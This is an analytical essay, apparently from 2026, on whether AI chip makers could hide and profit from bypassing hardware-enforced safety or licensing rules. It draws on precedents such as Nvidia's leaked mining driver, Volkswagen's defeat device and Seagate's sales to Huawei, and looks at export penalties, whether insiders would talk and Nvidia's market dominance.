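In February 2021 Nvidia tried to stop cryptocurrency miners from buying up its new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060. The card's drivers, the software through which a computer controls it, would recognise the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia announced the limit, along with a separate line of processors for professional miners, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told reporters that the limit was "not just a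 driver thing", because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021 with a limit on cryptocurrency mining. About two weeks later, Nvidia released a test driver to software developers and testers of early Windows versions. The driver lacked part of the limiting code, so cards that used it could mine at full speed. Smith (2021) reported on 16 March, in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, that two hardware news sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, had tested the driver and broken the news within days of its release.

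Nvidia said that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people already had copies. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and it had no expiry date. Smith estimated that an unlimited card could earn around $5 a day in profit, so at its list price of $329 it would pay for itself in about 66 days. The damage was limited, since the driver did not work on Linux, which large mining operations prefer, and some of the driver's other checks on mining still worked. Nvidia later restored the limit with another driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, but anyone who had kept the old one could presumably go on using it.

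By Nvidia's account, this was an accident and therefore not a bypass. Some commenters on Smith's article suspected that Nvidia did it on purpose, because it also profits from miners, but they had no way to check. The promise was also commercial, and no regulator enforced it. Still, the episode is direct evidence that Nvidia can release one signed file to undo a restriction on chips it has already sold. It also shows that Nvidia had software without the full limit for ordinary in-house development. A maker subject to a safety rule would probably have similar software, since engineers need to run chips freely to test them. The maker may then be able to bypass the rule without new engineering, by giving the development version to others.

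A licensing scheme for AI chips could recover from such a release somewhat better. If the chips can't go back to older firmware after an update, a corrected version can permanently replace the faulty one. But someone has to install the update, and a customer who benefits from the mistake has good reason not to.

### Exceptions for governments

Intel built a setting into its chips for a US government programme and left it out of its public documentation. The setting shuts down most of the Management Engine just after the computer starts. The engine is a small computer inside the chipset of Intel machines, with access to almost all the data on the machine. Ordinary owners can't remove it completely, because the main processor won't start without it. Three researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, announced in August 2017 that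 they had found the setting. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) identifies the programme, High Assurance Platform, as a security framework from the National Security Agency (NSA).

In a reply published in Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, Intel did not deny the connection. It said equipment manufacturers had requested the change because one of their customers was evaluating the programme. It added that the setting had received only limited testing and was "not an officially supported configuration".

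The researchers studied the version of the engine that came with Intel's Skylake processors in 2015, so the setting had stayed out of public view for about two years, or longer if earlier versions had it. Finding it took specialists, who had to work out how Intel had compressed the engine's software before they could read it. They also had some luck, because one of Intel's files contained a comment naming the programme, and a maker with more to hide would not have left it there. The researchers could not establish what else the setting changed in Boot Guard, Intel's protection for the start-up process.

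No one has identified a rule that Intel broke here. If anything, the setting improved security for the people who used it, by switching off a component that attackers might exploit. The case is relevant to AI chips because Intel agreed to an exception for one customer, put it in a product it sold to everybody, and told the public nothing until outsiders asked.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, is a darker case. From 1970, US intelligence and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. The German broadcaster DW reports that the owners rigged the machines so they could read the messages, and that more than 120 countries bought them. US intelligence had been using the company since the 1950s by agreement with its previous owner, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that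 oversees the intelligence services.

The public learned the full story in February 2020, 50 years after the takeover, when German, Swiss and American journalists obtained a secret history written by US intelligence. But the Swiss foreign intelligence service had obtained reliable information in autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weakened machines. The Swiss service kept this from its political superiors and began collecting the technical details so that it could read the messages too. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it, although the intelligence service already knew.

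GPDel concluded that Crypto AG had probably never supplied a weak machine to the Swiss authorities. It thought it important that Swiss officials could examine the machines they bought, or even influence their design, because the company developed and built its products in Switzerland. Foreign buyers had no comparable access, and their machines looked just as trustworthy. Similarly, a regulator that tests its own AI chips, or chips that the maker knows it will test, learns little about what other customers have received.

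Crypto AG is poor evidence about commercial cheating, though. Its owners were intelligence services that wanted information more than profit and were skilled at keeping secrets. It also added a weakness to its products, whereas a chip maker bypassing the rule would remove a restriction. The closest parallel for AI chips would be a maker that breaks an international agreement with its own government's help.

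### Software that recognised the test

Of the four precedents, only Volkswagen fits every part of the definition except the part about chips. It broke a legal duty on purpose, for its own commercial advantage. US law limited the nitrogen oxides that diesel cars could emit, and regulators tested cars in laboratories. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving the software turned them down, which improved the engine's performance but raised emissions to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

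The scheme ran from about May 2006 to November 2015 and covered about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*. It began when engineers designing a diesel engine had trouble meeting stricter US standards honestly and used software to evade them. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

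The regulators' own laboratory tests did not catch the software, which was designed to pass them. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, put measuring equipment in diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and published the results in 2014. California's regulator followed up, and Volkswagen offered other explanations for over a year before it admitted using the software in September 2015.

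An AI chip could in principle treat a regulator's test differently from ordinary use, just as these cars did. Buying some chips and letting their licences lapse would not catch this. Testing chips without warning, in the places where customers use them, would be safer. But that is much harder to arrange than a road test, because anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust, while large training runs happen in private data centres whose operators have good commercial reasons to keep strangers away from the machines.

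Volkswagen sold the same rigged cars to everyone, so every one of those cars contained evidence of the cheating. A chip maker might avoid this problem by limiting its bypass to one customer.

### Who would be in a position to notice

Exposing these cases took anywhere from days to half a century. Company size explains little of the difference. Who had the altered product, and whether they could measure what it did, mattered more. Thousands of people could download Nvidia's driver, and anyone with the card could watch the mining speed double. Volkswagen's customers had the cars, but few owned equipment to measure exhaust on the road. Crypto AG's customers had a strong motive to examine their machines, but most apparently lacked the skill or access to find the weakness.

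When a chip maker bypasses the rule for a favoured customer, the outsider who has the altered chips is that customer, who has no reason to complain because the chips keep working. Journalists will not get the special firmware by signing up for early releases. None of the four precedents is quite as bad for the regulator.

The regulator is better off if the maker weakens the rule for everyone, because competitors, security researchers and ordinary customers would then all have the product, and some of them would gain from exposing the change. A general bypass of a licence rule could come to light as quickly as Nvidia's driver did, because anyone could see that a chip without a valid licence still ran at full speed.

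### Whether insiders would talk

Even if no outsider can see the bypass, someone inside may report it. A maker the size of Nvidia has engineers who write the firmware, people who control the signing keys, salespeople, lawyers and support staff, and the customer has employees too. On this view, a bypass large enough to matter would involve too many people to stay secret for long.

A simple calculation gives the objection some force. Suppose each person who understands the scheme has the same chance *p* of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* such people, the chance that the secret survives for *t* years is:

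(1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If *p* is 1%, a secret among 500 people has about an 8% chance of lasting six months. A secret among 10 people has a 95% chance of lasting six months and a 61% chance of lasting five years. The 1% is an assumption, but the number of insiders makes a large difference for any plausible value.

How many people a maker would need to involve depends on which of its powers it uses. Weakening a design that hundreds of engineers work on would be risky, unless the change looked like an ordinary error. Signing a special version of the firmware for one customer might take a handful of people, or fewer if the version already exists for development. Leaving a flaw unrepaired takes only the people who decide which repairs come first. Getting around customer checks may need no conspiracy, if managers make clear that they want the sale to go through and nobody questions it.

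The important number is how many people understand that the company is breaking a rule, and it can be far smaller than the number who help. The person who uploads a firmware file usually has no reason to doubt its signature, and technicians in the customer's data centre may not know what licence the chips should have.

The Volkswagen case counts against the objection. According to DW, the company admitted that six supervisors had agreed to mislead regulators and customers, and that in 2012 officials told engineers to destroy a document describing the cheating, so people below the supervisors knew too. The Justice Department indicted, among others, quality control managers and people who dealt with the regulators, whom an outsider might have expected to object. The scheme ran for years without any of them exposing it to the public, and the first solid evidence came from outsiders with measuring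 equipment.

These cases may make secrecy look easier to keep than it is, because famous frauds tend to be the ones that lasted. A scheme that an employee reports in its second week gets little or no news coverage. But a scheme that nobody ever discovers leaves no record either. Without knowing how many there are of each, we can't estimate a leak rate from history. Volkswagen and Crypto AG do show that organisations with many employees can keep a secret for years, even if that isn't typical.

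The independence assumption is also doubtful. A maker would choose people it trusted, and any who talked would incriminate themselves. Pay, friendship and fear of prosecution might keep the whole group silent. But one investigation or bitter resignation can also lead several people to talk at once. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among the simplest forms of verification to set up, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They had states in mind, and a private company has fewer ways to frighten its staff. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers ought therefore to work better against a maker acting alone than against one backed by its government.

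A leak also has to reach someone who will act on it. The Swiss service that learned about Crypto AG in 1993 found the information too useful to publish, and the public didn't hear about it for 26 years. A government that discovered a bypass in its rival's chips, or in chips its own army was using, might also keep it secret.

For the first premise, therefore, the size of the bypass matters more than the size of the maker. If Nvidia stopped enforcing a rule for all its customers, somebody would probably expose it within weeks or months, which could be soon enough for a rule on where chips are located. But an arrangement with one large customer, known to ten people, could easily stay secret until a prohibited training run had finished.

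## When breaking the rule pays

A chip maker that could hide a bypass would still need a reason to attempt one. The argument's second premise is that the maker may gain more from a bypass than it loses, and for a company those gains and losses are largely financial.

### A condition for deterrence

Suppose a maker cares only about profit. *G* is the profit it gains from the bypass, and it keeps this profit whatever happens. *p* is the chance that a regulator catches and punishes it. *F* is the penalty, and *L* is the profit it loses afterwards because customers leave or governments restrict its business. On average the bypass brings in *G* and costs *p* × (*F* + *L*), so the maker complies when:

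*p* × (*F* + *L*) ≥ *G*

If a maker could sell $10 billion of chips to forbidden buyers at a 70% margin, *G* would be $7 billion. If the penalty were twice the value of the sales, *F* would be $20 billion. With no other loss, the chance of punishment would have to be at least 7 ÷ 20, or 35%, to deter the maker. If punishment also meant losing $30 billion of profit on later business, the minimum would fall to 7 ÷ 50, or 14%.

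The chance of punishment needed to deter the maker is always *G* ÷ (*F* + *L*). Since no chance can exceed 100%, better detection cannot deter the maker once *G* is larger than *F* + *L*. If the regulator in this example could impose a penalty of only $5 billion, and the maker lost nothing else, the maker would finish $2 billion ahead even if it were certain to be punished. The regulator would need a larger penalty or a way to shrink the gain.

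Confiscation is one way to shrink the gain. If a maker has to hand over the $7 billion as well as pay the $20 billion penalty, a 26% chance of punishment is enough to deter it (7 ÷ 27), and if punishment is certain, the bypass can't be profitable. US courts can order forfeiture in criminal export cases. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) puts total forfeitures in these cases at more than $81 million for fiscal 2025.

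A 70% margin is realistic for AI chips. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8% in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Margins this high make forbidden sales unusually tempting. At a 15% margin, the same $10 billion of sales would yield $1.5 billion in gross profit, and a 7.5% chance of the same penalty would be enough.

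### What US law can impose

US export law sets the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For wilful violations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page also lists criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any transaction covered by the export rules and bars others from taking part in such transactions with it. These are still the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown interrupted the inflation statistics that officials needed for the annual increase, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains.

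The maximum penalty for ordinary chip sales rises with their value, so it always exceeds the profit on them, and a 50% chance of the full penalty would deter a seller at any margin. But David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress in February 2026 that the penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He contrasted the fixed amount with the limit of about $1.2 million for illegal arms exports. The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. A House committee voted 44 to 0 in April 2026 to approve a bill raising these penalties, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). In the worked case, if the full penalty were four times the value of the sales, the chance of it needed to deter the seller would halve to 17.5%.

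A violation of a safety rule might not involve a sale on which to base the penalty. Suppose a maker lawfully sells 100,000 chips that need operating licences, and later signs firmware that lets them run without licences. The firmware may have no price, so there may be no transaction value to double. Under a law modelled on the export rules, a regulator that counted the release as one violation could fine the maker $374,474. If it counted each chip separately, the maximum would be about $37 billion. In the largest case so far, the Bureau did not count every item separately; it charged one company with 429 violations for about 7.4 million hard drives. Legislators could avoid the problem by basing penalties on the number of chips affected or on the maker's revenue. This would also cover a maker that kept its chips to train its own AI instead of selling them.

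### Seagate and Huawei

That company was Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for sales to Huawei of certain goods made outside the United States with American technology. Only two other companies in the world could make hard disk drives. According to the Bureau's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*, both promptly said in public that they had stopped selling to Huawei and would not resume without permission.

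Seagate carried on. At a conference on 14 September 2020, where a rival had just confirmed that it had stopped, Seagate's chief financial officer said, "I don't see any particular restriction for us". The company had considered only the last stage of its manufacturing, but the rule covered the whole process. Seagate used American-designed machines at earlier stages, including a laser system for finding tiny pits and bumps on the disks.

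Within days Seagate was Huawei's only supplier. Its hard-drive sales to Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. In December 2020 the two companies signed a three-year agreement that gave Seagate priority over Huawei's other suppliers, although it had no competitors left for this business. A senior manager at Seagate wrote "this is great!!!" when Huawei ordered another two million drives in January 2021.

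Later that month one of Seagate's manufacturing equipment suppliers notified it that the supplier's machines contained the relevant American technology, so under the rule Seagate would need a licence to sell Huawei any drives made with them. Seagate kept shipping. Between January and September 2021 it extended Huawei more than $1 billion in temporary credit, including $350 million that managers approved within minutes of the request. Seagate was also struggling to make enough drives, and the previous December a senior executive had explained that it had cut supply to an American customer "to support China".

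Seagate had supplied drives worth about $1.1 billion by the time the sales stopped at the end of September 2021. In August 2022 the Bureau sent the company a draft of its charges. Seagate at first replied that the rule did not cover its drives, the South China Morning Post reported in *Seagate sold hard drives to Huawei, breaking export rules, US alleges*. In April 2023 it settled, admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million in quarterly instalments of $15 million, the last due in July 2028. It also had to arrange three audits of its export compliance. The Bureau imposed a five-year export ban but suspended it on condition that Seagate made the payments and completed the audits.

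Whether this was a bypass depends on what Seagate's managers believed. Seagate announced what it was doing at a conference, which a company that means to break a rule in secret doesn't usually do, and the Bureau's order says that Seagate interpreted the rule incorrectly. But Seagate had good reasons to check its interpretation, because both of its rivals had read the rule differently and an equipment supplier had written to explain it. The order does not say that anyone at Seagate changed their mind or asked the Bureau for a ruling. Perhaps the managers sincerely believed a mistaken reading and had a financial incentive, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, not to re-examine it.

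A chip maker could make the same error. Rules about what a chip may compute would probably be vaguer than rules about who may buy a hard drive, and would leave more room for a profitable misreading. The deterrence condition doesn't cover this case well, because it assumes the maker knows it is breaking the rule. Heavy penalties can still help by giving the maker more reason to have its lawyers check for mistakes.

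Seagate also gained more because its rivals obeyed the rule and stopped selling to Huawei, which left Huawei with no other supplier. The same could happen under an AI safety rule, since each chip maker that complies leaves more customers for one that does not. The incentive to cheat may therefore be strongest when most other makers comply.

### What companies have paid

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) estimates that the penalty was more than twice the company's net profit on the sales. By that estimate, Seagate's profit was below $150 million, and it lost money after the penalty. A seller that knew the penalty in advance and expected no other loss would still have gone ahead if it thought the chance of punishment was well below half. Net profit may also understate the gain, because it usually deducts overheads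 that a company has to pay anyway.

The penalty was severe for Seagate mainly because the company's profit was small. The penalty came to 27% of the sales, while the legal maximum was about 200%. At the 27% rate, the chip maker in the worked case would pay $2.7 billion on sales that had earned it $7 billion in profit, so the penalty alone could not deter it.

Other companies have paid much more in relation to their sales. In February 2026 the Bureau announced that Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, would pay $252.5 million for shipments to a blacklisted Chinese company. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* notes that this was twice the value of the sales, and that the Bureau rarely imposes the maximum. An Ohio firm, Container Manufacturing, agreed to pay $1 million over about $265,000 worth of machine parts shipped to Russia, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement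 Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items*. A small exporter can pay more than twice the value of its shipments because the fixed amount applies to each violation.

The last column of the table shows the minimum probability of a penalty, at the same rate, that would deter a chip maker with a 70% margin and nothing else to lose.

| Company | Sales in question | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales | Chance needed to deter a maker with a 70% margin |
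|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container Manufacturing | About $265,000 | $1 million | About 380% | 19% |
| Applied Materials | About $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% | 35% |
| Seagate | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | Not even certainty would be enough |

The largest sales drew the smallest penalty relative to their value. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. Container Manufacturing knowingly broke the rules in two of its shipments, for example, and the Applied Materials case came under an administration that says it is tougher on violators. But there is no sign yet that the Bureau would demand $20 billion from a company that made $10 billion of illegal sales. The $300 million from Seagate was the Bureau's largest "standalone" penalty, which excludes settlements reached jointly with other agencies. In February 2026 Peters ranked the Applied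 Materials penalty second.

Penalties from the Bureau's civil and criminal cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that too many businesses had viewed export controls as "a cost of doing business", but that this had changed dramatically under the current administration. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that he was also there to discuss a request for a much larger budget, so he had reason to stress both the problem and the progress.

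Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for its latest quarter. At that rate, it earned enough to cover all the penalties from 2025 in about 11 hours. Penalties of this size would barely affect its accounts, but whether they would deter it depends on how much it would gain from the violation. A $300 million penalty is more than enough to deter even a company as rich as Nvidia from making a $20 million illegal sale, if the chance of punishment is reasonable.

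### The chance of punishment

The maker is punished only if someone notices the bypass, investigators prove it, and officials decide to act. If half of all bypasses were discovered, and officials proved and punished half of those, *p* would be 25%. That would not deter the maker in the worked case, even with a penalty of twice the sales.

The Bureau's shortage of staff makes each step less likely. Peters says its enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025 and that violators exploit its limited staff. Kessler said in July 2026 that investigators had more leads than they could follow. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, or about 25 per country, across all kinds of controlled exports. Nearly all took place after delivery. An inspector can then count servers and compare serial numbers, but would learn little about whether the servers' firmware enforces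 a safety rule.

Proof of knowledge is another obstacle. Under US export rules, a seller has "knowledge" of a violation if it is aware of a high probability that one will occur. This should cover a company that sees obvious warning signs, asks no questions and ships the goods. But a Senate subcommittee found that the Bureau had never brought a case against a company on this basis, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The definition is workable, since prosecutors have for decades won large penalties using very similar wording in the US law against foreign bribery. But until the Bureau uses it, companies that don't ask questions seem to face little risk.

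Rewards for informants could raise *p* without many more inspectors. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give people who report violations 10 to 30% of the fines collected, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025). On a penalty the size of Seagate's, that would be $30 million to $90 million. On the $20 billion penalty in the worked case, it would be at least $2 billion, enough to tempt even a senior, well-paid insider. Rewards this large would raise the annual chance that someone discloses a small conspiracy well above the 1% assumed earlier. But the reward depends on the fine, so an informant who expects the regulator to settle for very little has less reason to risk a career.

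### Staff who check their own customers

The analysis so far treats the maker as a single decision-maker weighing its profits. In practice, employees make many of the relevant choices, and they receive only a small share of *G* and would pay almost none of *F*.

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they will use them, and to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips, often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell and lose the sale if a buyer gives a bad answer.

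Suppose a salesperson stands to earn $400,000 from a large order, and would lose $2 million in future earnings if the company traced a diversion back to her. By the same formula, caution pays only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. The real chance is probably much lower. The chips may pass through several resellers before they turn up in the wrong country, perhaps two years later, and her file will contain every form the buyer had to complete. The company could face a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars, but she won't take that into account unless her managers make her.

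Even an honest inspector who has met the customer several times and likes him may accept an explanation for a half-empty data centre that a stranger would question. GZERO Media reports that prosecutors have accused several inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Fining the company is a poor way to deter anyone who does this, because they are cheating the company too.

A maker could correct these incentives by paying commission only after an independent inspector has found the chips where they should be, or by giving the checks to compliance staff who can stop a shipment and whose pay doesn't depend on sales. It would lose some sales, and perhaps some salespeople. It has good reason to accept this if it expects heavy penalties for diversion. Otherwise it may prefer the existing arrangement, since weak checks bring in revenue while head office remains ignorant of the details, which makes a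 violation harder to prove.

This motive is weaker than the one in the worked case, but it may be more important because it doesn't require anyone to decide to break the rule. The result may not count as a bypass by the chip maker, but the chips will end up in the same places.

### Does a large company have too much to lose?

One could reply that a large chip maker like Nvidia is safer to rely on than a small one because it risks losing far more than a fine. It deals with the same governments and large customers year after year, and a reputation for breaking safety rules could cost it more than it would earn from any single group of forbidden buyers.

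The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If a scandal cut Nvidia's profits by just 5% for a year, the company would lose about $13 billion at its current rate of earnings. In the worked case, the chance of being caught needed to deter a violation would then fall from 35% to 21%. Forbidden sales of $10 billion are also less than 9% of what Nvidia sells in a quarter. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter while assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Since Nvidia can grow this much while obeying the rules, it has little need to take a large risk for a few billion dollars more.

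Executives also have a personal reason for caution, because they risk prison as well as a fine on the company. A manager willing to gamble with shareholders' money might still refuse to sign firmware that evades the rules, even if discovery were unlikely. This deterrent is strongest against a deliberate, documented bypass and weaker where managers can say they misread the rule or trusted the sales staff.

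The reply works best for rules that affect a small part of the business, as export controls on China now do for Nvidia. A safety rule could affect much more. Suppose a licensing rule would reduce a maker's sales by 10%. At Nvidia's current rate, that would be about $46 billion a year, or $32 billion in profit at a 70% margin. If the maker could avoid this by quietly weakening the rule, and expected a $1 billion fine and $13 billion in lost profits if discovered, it would gain more than the $14 billion it stood to lose. Being larger would not deter the maker, because its gain from the bypass would grow along with the business it put at risk.

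Long-term thinking can also favour the bypass. Seagate signed a three-year agreement with Huawei that named Seagate a strategic supplier. A chip maker might break a rule, even at a loss on the immediate sales, to keep an important customer from switching to a rival's chips and software. *G* would then include years of later business. Individual managers may think on a shorter scale. Seagate's penalty came 19 months after its last illegal sale, and by then a manager could have collected a bonus and changed jobs.

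It is also unclear how much business a maker would lose. Customers that train models want fast GPUs delivered on time, and if they learned that the maker had given another customer special treatment, they might ask for the same. There is little sign that customers have deserted Nvidia during its recent troubles. Its longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over personal conduct on 12 November 2026, while Congress and prosecutors were examining how its chips had reached China. The forecast of $130 billion, 12% above the previous quarter, came five days later. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia maintains that it obeyed the law and large customers order well in advance. A proven bypass of a safety rule might alarm them more, but they could punish Nvidia only if they could buy elsewhere.

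## A dominant maker and the loss of outside pressure

A maker that breaks a safety rule for profit still faces pressure from governments, customers, suppliers, investors, staff and rivals. The argument's third premise is that this outside pressure may not stop it. Whether it does depends largely on how much the world relies on a single maker for AI computing power. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips* gives estimates of each maker's share for April to June 2026 from the research group Epoch AI.

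| Maker | Share of AI computing power shipped | What it does with the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% | Sells nearly all of them |
| Google | 25.4% | Runs most in its own data centres, for itself and for cloud customers |
| Amazon | 4.6% | Runs most in its own data centres, for itself and for cloud customers |
| AMD | 4.1% | Sells them |
| Huawei | 3.2% | Sells them, mostly in China |

Epoch AI compares chips by converting each into a number of Nvidia H100s, based on how many simple operations it can perform per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are rough, with most 90% confidence intervals extending by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If Google had shipped 1.5 times its estimated amount, and every other company exactly its estimate, Nvidia's share would still be a majority, at 56%.

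Nvidia looks more dominant by revenue than by computing power. The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia’s AI chip supremacy* puts Nvidia's share of the market for specialised AI chips at 92%. The two measures probably differ because Google runs most of its chips itself and so records no sale. Computing power is the better measure for a safety rule, since a chip can train a dangerous model whether or not anyone has sold it.

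### How dominance changes the odds

A rule that bound only Nvidia and Google would cover 88% of new AI computing power, and officials would have two companies to audit. But if Nvidia alone stopped complying, the rule would no longer cover more than 60% of new computing power.

Suppose each maker has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others. On average, the rule then covers 90% of new computing power, however many makers there are. With the five makers in the table, the chance that all comply is 0.9⁵, or 59%. More than half of new computing power escapes the rule whenever Nvidia doesn't comply, which has a 10% chance of happening. With twenty makers of equal size, the chance that all comply is 12%, but the chance that more than half escapes is less than one in a million.

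Dominance is therefore a bigger problem for some rules than for others. If the aim is to slow down a whole country's AI industry, a 5% leak may be tolerable, and the main danger is that Nvidia defects. If the aim is to prevent a single dangerous training run, 5% could be far too much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s, so a 5% leak would be about a million. Having few makers helps with a rule like this, because each additional maker could be another source of leaks.

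The calculation gives Nvidia the same 90% as everyone else, which is doubtful because a firm that others cannot easily do without may have less to fear from breaking the rule.

### Customers with few alternatives

Nvidia's main customers are large companies themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By Epoch AI's estimate, they also provided around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025, so Nvidia would notice if one of them cancelled its orders.

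These customers would have difficulty finding replacements. AMD and Amazon together ship 8.7% of new computing power. If the buyers of a quarter of Nvidia's chips switched to them, the two companies would have to ship 2.8 times as much as they do now. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Saluzzi, a partner at the brokerage Themis Trading, who has heard from people at data centres that they can buy from others "as long as those companies can supply them".

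Software also makes switching harder. Many AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and AMD says that its tools and Nvidia's "are not directly interchangeable". Some programs are easier to move. Amazon says that widely used AI tools such as PyTorch run on its Trainium chips without modification.

Some customers also rely on Nvidia for money. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) describes Nvidia as providing extensive financing to other technology companies, and Nvidia has said it would guarantee up to 25% of a deal to finance chips. A cloud company that needs this guarantee to get a loan can't easily boycott Nvidia. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, has backed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which the AI company Anthropic leases them.

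Anthropic is the best evidence that a customer can partly move away from Nvidia. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic increasingly objects to Nvidia's sales to China and is trying to rely less on Nvidia's chips, a shift that has brought Amazon and Google tens of billions of dollars in chip revenue. But Anthropic still relies heavily on Nvidia, and Amazon and Google are its two largest investors, so it had help that most customers would lack.

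### Suppliers, investors, rivals and staff

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors, and no other foundry could easily take over the work. Refusing Nvidia might cost TSMC less than the value of the lost orders, because it also supplies Nvidia's rivals, which would probably take much of the spare capacity in a shortage. But TSMC makes the circuits and doesn't see what firmware Nvidia later signs, so it would have to learn of most bypasses from someone else, and its refusal would stop only new chips.

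AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's main supplier is the South Korean company SK Hynix. Nvidia's dominance gives it an advantage over its memory suppliers. Samsung also makes this memory and wants more of Nvidia's orders, so a supplier that objected to Nvidia's conduct could lose business to a competitor.

Investors react to expected profits. When Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, shares in AMD and Broadcom rose because investors thought the turmoil might bring those companies customers. Investors would presumably also punish Nvidia if a bypass of the safety rules became public and cost it sales, but they have no reason to punish a secret bypass that raises its profits.

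Rivals would gain from exposing Nvidia if it bypassed safety rules, and the larger its market share, the more business they could hope to take. But a rule that reduces Nvidia's sales usually reduces theirs too. When Nvidia agreed in 2025 to pay the US government for permission to sell to China, AMD accepted the same terms, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, later said it was ready to pay, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Smaller makers may find it more profitable to follow Nvidia's lead than to report its violations.

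Staff can object internally. Asianet Newsable's *Meeks Claims Trump Negotiated Nvidia Chip Sales to China Scandal* reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says concerns about diversion reached Nvidia through an internal hotline. But a hotline leaves the decision with managers, so staff put more pressure on a company when they take their evidence outside it.

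### The campaign against the GAIN AI Act

Government can do more to a maker than any of these groups, but a dominant maker also has more influence over government. In December 2026 both chambers of Congress questioned Huang about chips reaching China. The Justice Department had also sent Nvidia subpoenas, although a person familiar with the matter told NPR (republished by KIOS) that investigators did not regard the company as a target. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chair, Tim Scott, telling Huang he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are". A smaller maker might not have drawn this much scrutiny. But a few weeks earlier, Vice President JD Vance had phoned Nvidia's board to ask for Huang back as chief executive, which he seems unlikely to have done for a smaller maker.

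Nvidia's influence was clearest in 2025, over the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included the measure in its draft of the annual defence bill in September. Exporters would have had to certify, among other things, that no American orders were waiting and that foreign buyers were not getting better terms. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) describes a stricter draft, which would have blocked exports of the most powerful chips to every country. The H100 exceeds that draft's limit more than three times over.

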